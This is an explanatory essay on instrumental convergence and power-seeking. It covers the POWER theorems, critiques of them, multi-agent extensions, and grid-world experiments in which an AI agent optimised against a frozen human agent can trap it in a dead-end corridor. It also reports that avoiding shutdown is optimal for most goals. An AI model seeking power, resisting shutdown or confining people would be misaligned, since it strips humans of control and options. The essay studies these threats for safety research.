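# When several agents want the same powerful position: how shared power-seeking incentives lead to conflict or to cooperation

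## Why one agent alone tends to seek power, and what a second agent changes

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals find many of the same means useful. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it prefers, whether a program, a person or a state, and its final goal is what it values for its own sake. A firm that wants to cure a disease and a firm that wants to sell advertising can both use money, skilled staff and the freedom to change plans. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most highly capable AI systems would, for the same reason, try to keep running and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument into a general thesis in 2012. Researchers have since proved versions of it for worlds in which only one agent acts.

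Most agents share their world with others. If the same territory or computing power is useful for a wide range of goals, several agents may pursue it at once. They may then fight over it, divide it, trade it or leave each other alone. The single-agent theorems come first because they explain why the shared incentive should exist.

### States, goals and POWER

The usual model is the Markov decision process. The world is always in one of a finite number of states. The agent picks an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns each state a number and represents the agent's final goal. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward k steps away by γ to the power k. The agent is far-sighted when γ is near 1 and cares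 about little beyond the next step when γ is near 0. An optimal policy achieves the largest total discounted reward possible in the environment.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, worked in this model and took power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, averages over many reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V(s, γ, R) − R(s) ]

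Here V(s, γ, R) is the total discounted reward that an optimal agent with goal R earns from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction in front rescales the sum, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1. The result is the reward per step that an agent can expect to earn from s before its goal is known.

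For example, an agent might have two routes to choose from. The first is a corridor that leads only to end state A. The second leads to a junction, where the agent can choose between end states B and C. End states are permanent, and each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The corridor has a POWER of 1/2 because the agent can only end up at A, whose reward averages 1/2. The junction has a POWER of 2/3 because the agent can still choose the better of B and C, and the higher of two such rewards averages 2/3.

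A far-sighted agent heads for the best of A, B and C, because the reward it collects in the corridor or at the junction hardly matters compared with the reward from staying in an end state forever. Each end state is equally likely to be the best, so the agent takes the second route for two thirds of random goals. A less patient agent, with a lower γ, favours that route less. When γ is 0, only the next state counts and the agent is equally likely to take either route. The probability of taking the second route rises towards two thirds as γ increases.

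The position with more POWER is not always the best choice for most goals. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* (Turner, posting as TurnTrout, 2019) describes a person who can go to college and then enter one of two careers, or go to trade school for a third. Trade school graduates can still attend college afterwards, so trade school leaves all three careers open and has the higher POWER. But for two thirds of goals it is best to go straight to college, because trade school would be a detour.

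### What the theorems establish

The two-thirds figure came from random rewards, but the theorems don't require rewards to be random. Instead, they use the different versions of a reward function that result from shuffling its values among the states. If the three end states are worth 10, 5 and 0, there are six ways to assign those values. A is best in two of them, and B or C is best in the other four. Turner and colleagues count a comparison as true for "most" goals when, for every reward function, at least as many of the shuffled versions satisfy the comparison as contradict it.

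A state provably has at least as much POWER as another, for most goals and at every discount factor, if the futures open from the first contain a copy of the futures open from the second. A copy means the same set of futures after some states have swapped labels. Under similar symmetry, the action that keeps more options open is optimal for most goals. Real environments seldom have exact symmetry, but a looser condition is enough for agents that care only about their average reward over unlimited time. These agents tend to finish in the larger of two sets of long-run outcomes. Such models usually represent shutdown as a single end state that the agent cannot leave. If the agent could otherwise reach several other lasting outcomes, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions.

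The proofs assume that the world is finite, that the agent sees all of it and acts optimally, and that no one else makes decisions. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they do not yet understand formally when or why power-seeking disempowers others.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the result does not require optimal play. It replaced the optimal agent with any procedure that has an adjustable setting, such as a utility function or even a single number. A procedure is retargetable from A to the pair B and C if, whenever a setting leads it to choose A, some reshuffling of that setting leads it to choose B or C. If n different reshufflings do this for every such setting, and never produce the same setting twice, then at least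 n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller. For an agent that picks the outcome it values most, n is 2 here, which matches the earlier count of four against two. A procedure that picks A under every setting is not retargetable, so the result does not apply to it.

Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* as an example. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores so poorly that it stays in the first room whatever value the designers put on the game's items. A learner that can reach three more rooms will find a sword as well as a key. If the designers swap the values of the two items, an agent that used to stay in the first room leaves it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, meaning that a change of reward can more easily redirect the agent, and that the tendency to seek power should therefore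 grow with capability.

End states represent money or energy poorly, because agents gather and spend these resources. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly. Its universe consists of regions, and at each step the agent divides its resources among them and acts in each one. Actions can use up resources or produce new ones, and having more resources makes more actions possible. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it places on each region's final state, and it is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there changes that sum.

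The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a course of action that may need resources to start but eventually returns them and yields something new. Solar panels, for example, take energy to build and later return it. Suppose that a region the agent is indifferent to offers a cheap lunch, that taking it is compatible with the agent's plans elsewhere, and that the proceeds allow a better outcome elsewhere than the agent could get with no outside resources. Then every optimal strategy draws resources from that region. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's condition could matter to the agent.

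This model treats the inhabitants of a region as part of the environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent will trade with them only while trade brings in more than force would. They concede that the model can handle other agents only if the first agent can already predict the results of its actions towards them. Trade and force are the right options to compare, but the return on force depends on how the inhabitants resist, and they are planning too.

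### How far to trust the single-agent results

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts part of the thesis and proves a limit to it. He identifies an agent's position with the set of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely to choose it. But in many pairs of positions, each offers lotteries that the other lacks. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent veto any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it boost one outcome's chance to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each. An agent that wants only to avoid one disaster prefers the veto, because it guarantees a good result while the boost gives only an 11/12 chance of one. If the agent instead cares about just one outcome, it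 prefers the boost, which gives it a 1/4 chance of that outcome rather than 1/9. We can't say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals, and Tarsney shows that no complete ranking by power can avoid this problem.

He makes an exception for near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because nearly every goal makes it attractive. But he thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little in a world with several agents, where nobody can get close to such power, and where pursuing power is risky and closes off other good things.

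In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not establish that many agents will pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. He distinguishes this claim from the weaker claims that power would help with many goals and that many agents will pursue it. Money would help him with many goals, he points out, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other things as well.

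His sharpest objection is to the counting of states. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does nothing harmful. Dreamland now holds more options than the rest of the world, so by the theorem most goals lead into it. Either this is an easy remedy for the danger, or a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, in which case counting states was a poor guide from the start. The two-route example has the same weakness. Dividing end state A into ten rooms makes most goals favour the first route. That is the correct answer if agents care which room they get, but if they don't, it only reflects how the states were counted. The count is informative only when the options differ in ways that matter to the agents' goals.

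Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent from the shuffled goals. Most reshufflings of a decent person's values would be monstrous, but that does not mean the person nearly became a monster, because neither upbringing nor training picks values by shuffling. This seems right as a point about forecasting, so anyone predicting a particular system needs evidence about how it acquired its goals.

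Turner came to share some of this unease. He argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained system does not generally aim at reward. Reward signals change a network during training, but the finished network may pursue something else. By 2024 he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the optimal-policies paper because he feared it misled people about what reinforcement learning produces. He had a higher opinion of the retargetability result, which does not require the agent to be optimal.

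These criticisms weaken the forecast that any given AI system will seek power. They don't affect the question of what happens between several agents if their goals lead them to seek the same position. That question applies to people, firms and states as much as to programs.

### A second agent at the junction

Now a second far-sighted agent begins at the same starting point, with random rewards independent of the first agent's. Each agent earns reward only for its own end state. Each takes the second route with probability 2/3, so both take it in 4/9 of cases. Both want B in 1/9 of cases and both want C in another 1/9, so they want the same end state on that route in only 2/9 of cases.

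To get a rate of conflict from either figure, we also need to know how many agents each place can hold, which depends on the environment and not on the reward functions. If the junction holds one agent and the first to arrive shuts the other out, all of the 4/9 are clashes. In half of these, one agent is heading for B and the other for C, so they clash over the junction even though their goals are compatible. If the junction has room for both and only the end states are exclusive, clashes on the second route fall to 2/9. (Both agents want A in a further 1/9 of cases, and they clash there too if A holds only one.) If every place has room for two, the agents never clash, although the junction is just as useful to each of them as before.

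The gap widens as the position becomes more powerful. With ten end states beyond the junction instead of two, both agents want to go through it in 100/121 of cases, about 83%, but they want the same end state beyond it in only 10/121, about 8%. More options make a position useful for more goals, but they also make two unrelated goals less likely to lead to the same end state. Whether such a position leads to more or less conflict therefore depends almost entirely on whether agents can share it.

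Two agents can value the same thing without being rivals for it. Tarsney gives the example of a group ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, and all are so meek that they would go along with any other topping someone proposed. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza in Tarsney's sense, and nobody has less of it because the others have it too. Agents are rivals for something when one agent having it wholly or partly denies it to the other. A position of this kind is contested when several agents value it.

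As Tarsney notes, the harmony is fragile because it depends on every agent being willing to defer. Suppose the two-route example is changed so that the world as a whole ends in A, B or C, and both agents share the outcome. Agents with the same favourite, who were rivals when each end state had room for only one of them, are now allies. This happens in 1/3 of cases. In the other 2/3 they want different outcomes, and one agent can be sure of getting its favourite only if the other can't block it. Whether two agents with a given pair of goals cooperate or conflict can therefore depend on their environment.

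### Games, equilibria and costly conflict

Once each agent's best move depends on what the other does, an optimal policy in the single-agent sense no longer exists, and we need game theory to analyze the situation. A game specifies the players, each player's available strategies, and the payoff each receives for every combination of strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Stavrianos, who worked with Turner on extending POWER to several agents, gives the example of a team project in which each member does what best serves their own aims, given what their teammates are doing. A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium may not be good for any player.

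Games differ in how far the players' interests conflict. At one extreme, all players receive the same payoff, and their only difficulty is coordinating. At the other extreme, in constant-sum games, the payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is another's loss. Chess is constant-sum if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, because the total is always zero. Most interactions between agents fall between these extremes and are called mixed-motive games, because the players share some interests and conflict on others.

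Suppose two agents both need to pass through the junction repeatedly for separate purposes. Each can guard the junction, which uses some of its resources, or leave it open. The payoffs below are invented, with the first agent's listed first.

| | Second agent leaves it open | Second agent guards |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent leaves it open** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **First agent guards** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

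The first agent does better to guard the junction whatever the second does. Guarding gets it 10 instead of 8 if the second leaves the junction open, and 4 instead of 2 if the second also guards. The second agent faces the same choice, so both guard and get 4 each. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, though both would have gotten 8 if they had left the junction open. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, and its result is a costly conflict, meaning an outcome that is worse for every agent than another available outcome.

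In a constant-sum game, conflict cannot leave every player worse off than another outcome would, because the players' payoffs always add up to the same total. A contest over a junction with room for only one agent is constant-sum only if the struggle itself uses nothing up. Once the agents spend effort on guarding, damage each other or lose time, the total depends on how they settle the matter, and even bitter rivals share an interest in limiting these losses.

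## How one agent's power depends on what the others do

Turner and colleagues define POWER as a property of a state, but when a second agent is present, how much an agent can achieve from a state also depends on what the other agent does. Suppose two agents meet at a one-lane bridge. An agent that drives on while the other waits gets 3. An agent that waits gets 1, whatever the other does. If both drive on, they block each other and each gets 0. Being at the bridge is therefore worth 3 to an agent if the other waits, but only 1 if the other drives on, because its best reply is then to wait.

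The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent drives on while the other waits. In the third, each drives on with probability 2/3, and driving on and waiting both earn 1 on average. The first agent can therefore expect either 3 or 1, and the bridge and the agents' goals don't determine which, even if both agents play sensibly.

Turner first thought of measuring power as what an agent can achieve against everyone else's best efforts to stop it. By that measure, each agent at the bridge has a power of 1, the reward for waiting. He decided this wasn't quite right. Other agents seldom devote themselves to stopping one particular agent, and a worst-case measure leaves out what they would willingly let it have. The deferential friends in Tarsney's pizza example would count as nearly powerless, although each could have had any topping.

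### POWER in a Bayesian game

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, posting as midco and TurnTrout, 2021) instead holds the other players' strategies fixed, whatever they are. Its setting is a Bayesian game, in which each player learns its own "type" before acting. The type determines what the player values, like the randomly drawn goal in the single-agent definition. Everyone knows how likely each combination of types is. The players then act once, without seeing each other's choices. A strategy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every type the player might have.

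If σ is the full list of strategies and σ₋ᵢ is the list without player i's, then:

POWER(i, σ) = average over types tᵢ of [ max over actions aᵢ of fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ]

Here fᵢ is the reward that player i expects from action aᵢ when its type is tᵢ and the others follow σ₋ᵢ. The reward is an expectation because the player doesn't know the others' types and the others may randomise. A player's POWER is the reward it expects from its best reply to the others' strategies under each of its possible goals, averaged over those goals.

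In the team-project example, your POWER is highest when your teammates do whatever you ask and lowest when they sabotage whatever you try. Stavrianos and Turner treat a Nash equilibrium as the typical case between these extremes.

The formula for a player's POWER uses the best move available to that player, regardless of the strategy it actually follows, so a player's mistakes affect only the POWER of the others.

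### The power-scarcity theorem

Stavrianos and Turner proved that in a constant-sum game whose rewards total c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and that the sum equals c exactly when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof starts with one player of one type. Its best action earns at least as much as its strategy earns on average, because an average can't exceed the largest of the numbers that go into it. Averaging over types gives POWER(i, σ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ), where Uᵢ(σ) is the reward that player i actually expects under the current strategies. Adding up over all players gives:

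Σ POWER(i, σ) ≥ Σ Uᵢ(σ) = c

Only the last step uses the constant-sum assumption. If the rewards add up to c in every outcome, the expected rewards also add up to c. The two sides are equal only if every player plays a best response for every type it might have, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium in a Bayesian game.

For example, a guard and an intruder each choose one of two doors. The guard keeps a prize worth 1 if they choose the same door, and otherwise the intruder takes it. When both choose by tossing a fair coin, neither can expect more than 0.5 by changing strategy, so each has a POWER of 0.5 and the total is 1.

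Now suppose the guard always takes the left door while the intruder keeps tossing a coin. The intruder could win every time by going right, so its POWER is 1. The guard's POWER is still 0.5, because it catches the intruder half the time whichever door it takes. The total is now 1.5.

The intruder still tosses its coin and wins half the time. The extra 0.5 is what it could gain by playing better. In any constant-sum game, total POWER equals c plus the players' combined loss from not making their best replies. Stavrianos and Turner describe this loss as double-counted because the player who made the mistake could have avoided it and an opponent can profit from it. They give the example of chess between two beginners, where either player could easily win by playing optimally against the other's actual moves.

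### Does better play make power scarcer?

When the guard starts to randomise, its own POWER stays the same, but the intruder can no longer exploit the guard's habit. Stavrianos and Turner suggest from this that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them.

That is true once neither player can improve any further, but not necessarily at each step on the way. Suppose the intruder notices that the guard always goes left, and so always goes right. It now plays perfectly against this guard, but it has become predictable. The guard could win every time by switching doors, so the intruder's improvement raises the guard's POWER to 1 and the total from 1.5 to 2.

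Stavrianos and Turner connect their result to Turner's earlier Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture. The conjecture is that goals out of line with human values tend to make catastrophic behaviour optimal, because they give agents an incentive to gain power. A catastrophe here is an event that destroys others' ability to get what they want. On this view, agents do not fight over resources until they are sufficiently advanced. The result that POWER becomes scarcer as agents become more skilled seems to fit this view.

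The theorem applies only loosely to conflict over power. The guard and the intruder were opponents from the start, and as they got better at the game they left each other fewer openings but became no more opposed. In a constant-sum game the total payoff is also fixed, so a fight can't leave every agent worse off, and we can't use the theorem to predict when capable agents will start a fight that does.

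### Is the result obvious?

A commenter on the post, adamShimi, thought the result was obvious, since if one side plays a constant-sum game better, the other side has less room to get what it wants. Turner replied that it hadn't been obvious to him. He had expected total POWER to stay constant in these games however badly people played, and he didn't believe the theorem when Stavrianos first proposed it. He was excited to be able to prove that power is scarce among agents with opposed goals, using a notion of power that mirrors the one in the single-agent theorems.

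On rereading, adamShimi realised that POWER measures how well a player could do if nobody else changed what they do, not whether that player will win, and came to like the idea somewhat more. But adamShimi also pointed out that the new definition creates a new problem, because we have to work out what all the other players will do before we can compute anyone's POWER.

Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, found it strange that total power increases as everyone plays worse. He suggested "useful power", meaning a player's share of the total. Turner thought this would be misleading because it would make a quantity that varies look constant.

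Much of this disagreement is about the word "power". POWER measures the opportunities that others leave a player, assuming the player will find them. A chess beginner facing another beginner has as much POWER as a grandmaster would have in the same position against the same opponent, although the beginner will miss most of the winning moves. POWER is therefore a poor guide to who will win between weak players, and a better one when the players are strong enough to use their opportunities.

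### Opposed goals and unrelated goals

The constant-sum condition is strict because the rewards must add up to c for every combination of types. If the guard's type stays fixed while the intruder's changes, the total can stay at c only if the intruder's reward for each outcome stays the same. So if every combination of types is possible, no player's reward depends on its type, and the average over goals covers only one goal.

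The theorem covers agents whose goals vary only if the goals vary together, so that they stay opposed. If the intruder sometimes wants the guard to catch it, the guard must want to let it go in exactly those cases. Goals drawn independently, like those of the two agents at the junction, don't meet this condition. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that unrelated goals are opposed.

Stavrianos hoped to generalize the result. In the comments, he wrote that a general version would give us reason to expect an AI with goals "orthogonal(ish)" to human goals to compete with humanity for POWER. But when another commenter asked whether power-scarcity holds outside constant-sum games, he answered that this was only a conjecture. Tarsney, who measures power differently, also leaves open the question of when agents with a wide range of goals would have reason to disempower others.

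The first steps of the proof hold in any game, including the earlier one in which two agents each guard a junction or leave it open. When both guard, each gets 4 and can't do better by switching alone, so their POWER adds up to 8. When both leave the junction open, each gets 8 but could get 10 by starting to guard, so their POWER adds up to 20. Moving from open access to the conflict of mutual guarding therefore reduces both agents' POWER rather than transferring it from one to the other.

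### Partly aligned goals

When players with identical rewards settle on the best outcome, each has as much POWER as possible. Stavrianos and Turner suspected that identical rewards alone would ensure this, but the players may settle on a worse outcome. Suppose two players both get 2 if they meet at A, 1 if they meet at B, and nothing if they miss each other. If both go to B, neither can do better by switching alone, and each has a POWER of 1 instead of 2.

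Shared goals don't guarantee that power is evenly spread, either. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis point out that training a team of agents only to do well at a common task can concentrate power. One agent's failure may then ruin the reward of every agent.

The follow-up post *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021) looked for a measure that covers everything between identical and opposed goals. It compares three totals:

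rewards the players actually get ≤ best total available in any one outcome ≤ sum of each player's own best reward

At the guarded junction these totals are 8, 16 and 20. The agents lose 8 because they fail to coordinate on leaving the junction open. The remaining gap of 4 comes from their differing interests, since each would most like to be the only one guarding. In a constant-sum game the first two totals are always equal, so coordination gains nothing. When the agents have identical rewards, the last two totals are equal.

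The follow-up uses the second gap to measure misalignment, but this measure has some awkward properties. In the post's versions of the games, a prisoner's dilemma and the zero-sum game Matching Pennies both score 2 because of their arbitrary reward sizes, although only the prisoner's dilemma lets the players gain by cooperating. Adding one implausible but hugely valuable outcome, such as a lottery win, can also change the score drastically. The post ends with a list of unanswered questions, including "how the heck does this all connect back to POWER-scarcity?"

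*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) develops a similar idea for people who delegate decisions to AI agents. In its example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a seafront road worth 2, with a penalty if both take the same route. Each car could get 6 on its own, but the best average the two can get is 4.

Sourbut and colleagues measure collective alignment by comparing each player's preferences, after rescaling, with those of the group as a whole. The measure equals 1 when all players have the same preferences. They prove that the gap between what everyone would ideally get and what the group can achieve is at most a fixed multiple of the misalignment. This limits the loss that differing goals make unavoidable, but the players may lose more in practice. Even players with nearly the same goals can end up in a damaging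 conflict. Sourbut and colleagues construct games in which alignment is as close to perfect as you like, every agent plays optimally and there is only one equilibrium, yet the players' total payoff is almost the worst possible.

### Power over several moves

Stavrianos and Turner define POWER for a single round of simultaneous moves. An agent acting alone can seek power by moving to a state with more POWER, but the one-round game has no such state to move to. In that game, an agent can't raise its POWER by changing its own strategy; only changes in the others' strategies can raise it.

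An agent that could influence the others before they act might gain a lot. If one driver at the bridge visibly locks its steering wheel and drives on, the other's best choice is to wait, and the first driver gets 3. Turner mentions this kind of advantage, using the game of Chicken as an example, but treats it as out of scope. Committing first can also backfire. If a guard announces in advance which door it will defend, the intruder can use an unguarded door and take the prize.

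Stavrianos and Turner planned to extend POWER to stochastic games, in which several agents act repeatedly and their combined actions determine the next state. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) introduced a measure for this setting, though its purpose was to help design AI systems that protect human power. Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as a set of states that a person might want to reach. They estimate the person's probability of reaching each possible goal, raise each probability to an exponent such as 2, add the results, and take the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, has 0 bits, because squaring the probabilities gives less weight to outcomes the person can't reliably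 bring about.

The model gives each person fixed beliefs about how other people behave instead of assuming an equilibrium, which avoids the problem of several equilibria. It assumes that people plan for the worst action the AI system has not promised to avoid, then calculates their power from what the system will actually do. A promise that rules out harmful actions can therefore increase people's power by letting them plan with more confidence.

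Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) derives much of the formula from axioms, including one that power should increase when capability shifts from a harder goal to an easier one. The newer measure still needs a model of how people behave for each goal they might have, so the difficulty that adamShimi raised remains. An error in that model causes an error in the estimate of everyone's power.

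*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one party's gain comes at another's expense when nobody intends harm. In its simulated grid worlds, a user and a bystander each try to reach their own target squares while an AI assistant moves boxes around. The assistant was trained to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions influence what happens next. Compared with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random, it reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions.

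These simulations show that one party can lose power even when no one has a goal opposed to theirs. How often this happened depended heavily on the assistant's objective, even when the layout of walls and boxes stayed the same. The bystander never learns to respond to the assistant, so the results don't describe an equilibrium between agents that adapt to each other.

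## Grid-world experiments with two agents whose goals are unrelated

Turner and colleagues only conjectured that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense, and the power-scarcity theorem applies only when the players' rewards add up to a constant. In *Instrumental convergence*, Harris and Suo (2022) simulated two agents with unrelated rewards in small grid worlds and computed each agent's POWER in every possible arrangement. Arrangements that gave one agent more POWER tended to give the other less. They named this pattern "instrumental misalignment-by-default" because the agents disagree about which situations are useful even though their final goals are unrelated.

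### How the experiments work

The agents move at the same time, each to a neighbouring cell of the grid, or stay where they are. A joint state records both positions, so a 3×3 grid has 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. One agent, H, stands for a human, and the other, A, for a powerful AI system. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a reward function for each agent, which gives every joint state a random number between 0 and 1.
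2. Find H's optimal policy while A moves at random.
3. Freeze H's policy and find A's optimal policy against it.
4. Let both agents follow these policies, and calculate each agent's total discounted reward from every joint state.

Each agent's POWER at each joint state is an average over many pairs of reward functions, with the same subtraction and rescaling as in the single-agent formula.

The order of training reflects the assumption that a powerful AI system might learn so much faster than people that human behavior seems fixed while the system adapts to it. Nature seems fixed to people in the same way, because they learn much faster than evolution works. Training the agents one after the other also avoids the problem of multiple equilibria that arose in the one-lane bridge example.

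The drawback is that POWER means something different for each agent. A's POWER is what A can achieve with its best response to H, as in Stavrianos and Turner's definition. H's POWER is what H earns from a policy it learned while A moved at random, so H's own mistakes lower its POWER.

### The 3×3 grid

When the two agents had identical rewards, they necessarily had identical POWER at every joint state, because both always collected the same reward at the same time. H had slightly more POWER when A was in the centre and H was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), because A had the better policy and could make better use of the centre for both of them.

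With unrelated rewards, H had the most POWER when it stood in the centre and A stood in a corner. H had less POWER when A's position gave A more options. A also had the most POWER in the centre, but H's position had almost no effect on A's POWER. Across the 81 joint states, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs was about −0.5. One agent's POWER therefore tended to be lower where the other's was higher, and a linear relationship between them accounts for about a quarter of the variation in either.

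The agents in this experiment could pass through each other and stand in the same cell, so A never blocked H. A's options still left H worse off because the rewards belong to joint states, so each move by A changes the rewards available to H. For example, H might value the top-left cell at 0.9 when A is in the centre and at 0.1 when A is one cell to the right.

A one-step game shows how this produces the pattern. H and A each choose left or right at the same time, and each agent has a random reward between 0 and 1 for each of the four combinations. If A can only go left, H picks the better of two rewards and gets 2/3 on average. If A can go either way, H has to choose without knowing what A will do, so each of H's moves is worth the average of two rewards. H picks the move with the better average and gets about 0.62. H therefore gets about 0.05 less when A has both options, although A gains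 nothing from H's loss.

A's average rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because A knows H's frozen policy and can always pick the better of its two rewards. A would get the same 2/3 if H had only one move, which matches A's indifference to H's position on the grid. If H could see A's move before choosing, H's average would also return to 2/3. In this small game, H's average falls because H must act without knowing what A will do, and the agents do not compete for any cell.

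Over many steps, A can also steer the pair towards joint states that suit it, and these will seldom suit H. With 81 joint states and independent rewards, the two agents share a favourite in only 1 case in 81. Their goals are statistically unrelated, but both concern the same world, which can be in only one state at a time, as in the shared-outcome version of the two-route example.

Suppose instead that each agent cared only about its own cell. As long as the agents could pass through each other, neither could affect the other. Each agent's POWER would depend only on its own cell, so the correlation across the 81 joint states would be exactly zero. The result on the 3×3 grid therefore depends on each agent caring where the other one stands. In real life, a government may care a great deal about where its neighbour's army is, but a person who wants to build a house usually doesn't mind which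 houses strangers build in another town. Two such people could have unrelated goals without getting in each other's way.

### How much agreement cancels the effect?

Harris and Suo varied how similar the agents' goals were. They gave both agents the same reward function with probability β and independent ones otherwise, so the correlation between the agents' rewards was β. The correlation between their POWERs was negative at low β, rose as β increased, and reached zero when β was about 0.2.

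At β = 0.2, one pair of agents in five has identical goals, and the goals of the other four are as unrelated as before. The result therefore doesn't show that two agents can coexist once they agree on a fifth of what they want. POWER is an average over pairs, so its value at each joint state is a weighted average of its values in the two extreme cases. The pairs with identical goals cancel out the others in the statistic, but they change nothing for two agents whose goals are unrelated. The threshold might be quite different if every pair agreed partly, and Harris and Suo say that the curve depends strongly on how the goals are mixed.

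They also warn against using a correlation to measure alignment outside such toy examples. Two agents' rewards can be highly correlated overall even when A's best states are among H's worst. A heads for its best states, so H ends up badly off.

### A maze, with and without collisions

The larger experiments used a maze of 31 cells, with dead ends, corridors and junctions. In *Summary of the sequence*, Harris mapped the POWER of a single agent in this maze before adding a second. A short-sighted agent had about the same POWER at every junction, less in the corridors and least at the dead ends. For a far-sighted agent, POWER was concentrated around the middle of the maze, which is at most seven steps from any cell. Harris took this as a hint that several far-sighted agents might compete for a few central positions, but noted that experiments with one agent couldn't show whether they would.

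The two-agent experiments compared discount factors of 0.1 and 0.99, and worlds with and without a "no-overlap rule". The rule prevents agents from sharing a cell, so an agent standing in a corridor blocks it. The two agents' rewards were unrelated in every experiment, and the table gives the correlation between their POWERs.

| | Agents can share a cell | No-overlap rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted (0.1)** | −0.54 | −0.45 |
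| **Far-sighted (0.99)** | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, but they give little support to the hint from the single-agent maze. When the agents could share cells, the far-sighted pair disagreed less about which states were useful than the short-sighted pair did. Under the no-overlap rule, the two pairs had about the same correlation. Far-sightedness changed how collisions affected the agents' values, but it did not make the agents more opposed overall.

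For short-sighted agents, the no-overlap rule made the correlation less negative. Two joint states show why. H stands in the same cell in both, but A is next to H in a corridor in one and further away at a junction in the other. When the agents could share cells, H's POWER was 0.680 with A in the corridor and 0.653 with A at the junction, where A had more options. Under the no-overlap rule, H's POWER with A in the corridor fell to 0.640 because A now blocked one of H's moves. With A at the junction it hardly changed, at 0.651, so H now had more POWER there than with A in the corridor.

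A also had less POWER when it stood next to H. Both agents were therefore better off keeping their distance, and this shared interest offset part of their disagreement. Harris and Suo describe the agents as collaborating to avoid each other, but that overstates it, because neither agent needs to consider the other's interests or make an agreement. Two people walking towards each other on a pavement share a similar interest in not colliding.

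These figures also show how much is at stake between the agents, which a correlation does not, since it could be strongly negative even when very little is at stake. When the agents could share cells, A's move from the corridor to the junction lowered H's average by only 0.027. An agent that wandered at random would average 0.5, so H's advantage over wandering shrank from 0.180 to 0.153, about 15%.

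### Corridor-blocking

For far-sighted agents, the no-overlap rule made the correlation more negative because of a dead-end corridor in the upper right of the maze. If H is inside the corridor and A stands at the entrance, H can't get out. H had unusually little POWER in the two cells where A could trap it. A had its highest POWER at the joint states where H was in one of these cells and A was close enough to shut it in.

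Signs of this option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above a discount factor of 0.9. A has to spend a few steps reaching the entrance before it gets the lasting benefit of confining H. At a discount factor of 0.1, the next step carries 90% of the weight, so the later benefit hardly counts. Rewards more than ten steps away carry about 35% of the weight at 0.9 and about 90% at 0.99. Harris and Suo say the sudden change surprised them, but they describe it as an anecdotal observation and don't give data for the discount factors in between.

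A's high POWER doesn't mean that A usually traps H, because to keep H in the corridor, A has to stay at the entrance and give up its own freedom to move. When a commenter asked about negotiators who tie their own hands to force a concession, Harris gave this as an example of a similar trade-off. A valued being able to trap H, but preferred to keep its own options open rather than use that ability. A state can have high POWER because it allows a threat that the agent would carry out under only a few of its possible goals.

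Shutting H in a corridor gives A more control over where both agents are, which matters because A's rewards depend on both positions. If A's rewards depended only on its own cell, trapping H would help A only by keeping H out of its path.

### Would H fall for it twice?

H learned its policy while A moved at random. A randomly moving agent that blocked the corridor would soon wander off, so H had little reason to learn to avoid the corridor. H keeps following the same policy after A has been optimised against it, no matter how often A can exploit it. If H could adapt, it might stay out of the corridor whenever A was near, or leave sooner. These experiments don't show how much of its advantage A would then keep.

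The policy that A follows during H's training also affects the results. Harris and Suo had A move randomly throughout, but in early tests they found that H was easier to exploit if A had followed a fixed, predictable policy while H was learning. They suggest studying this choice systematically.

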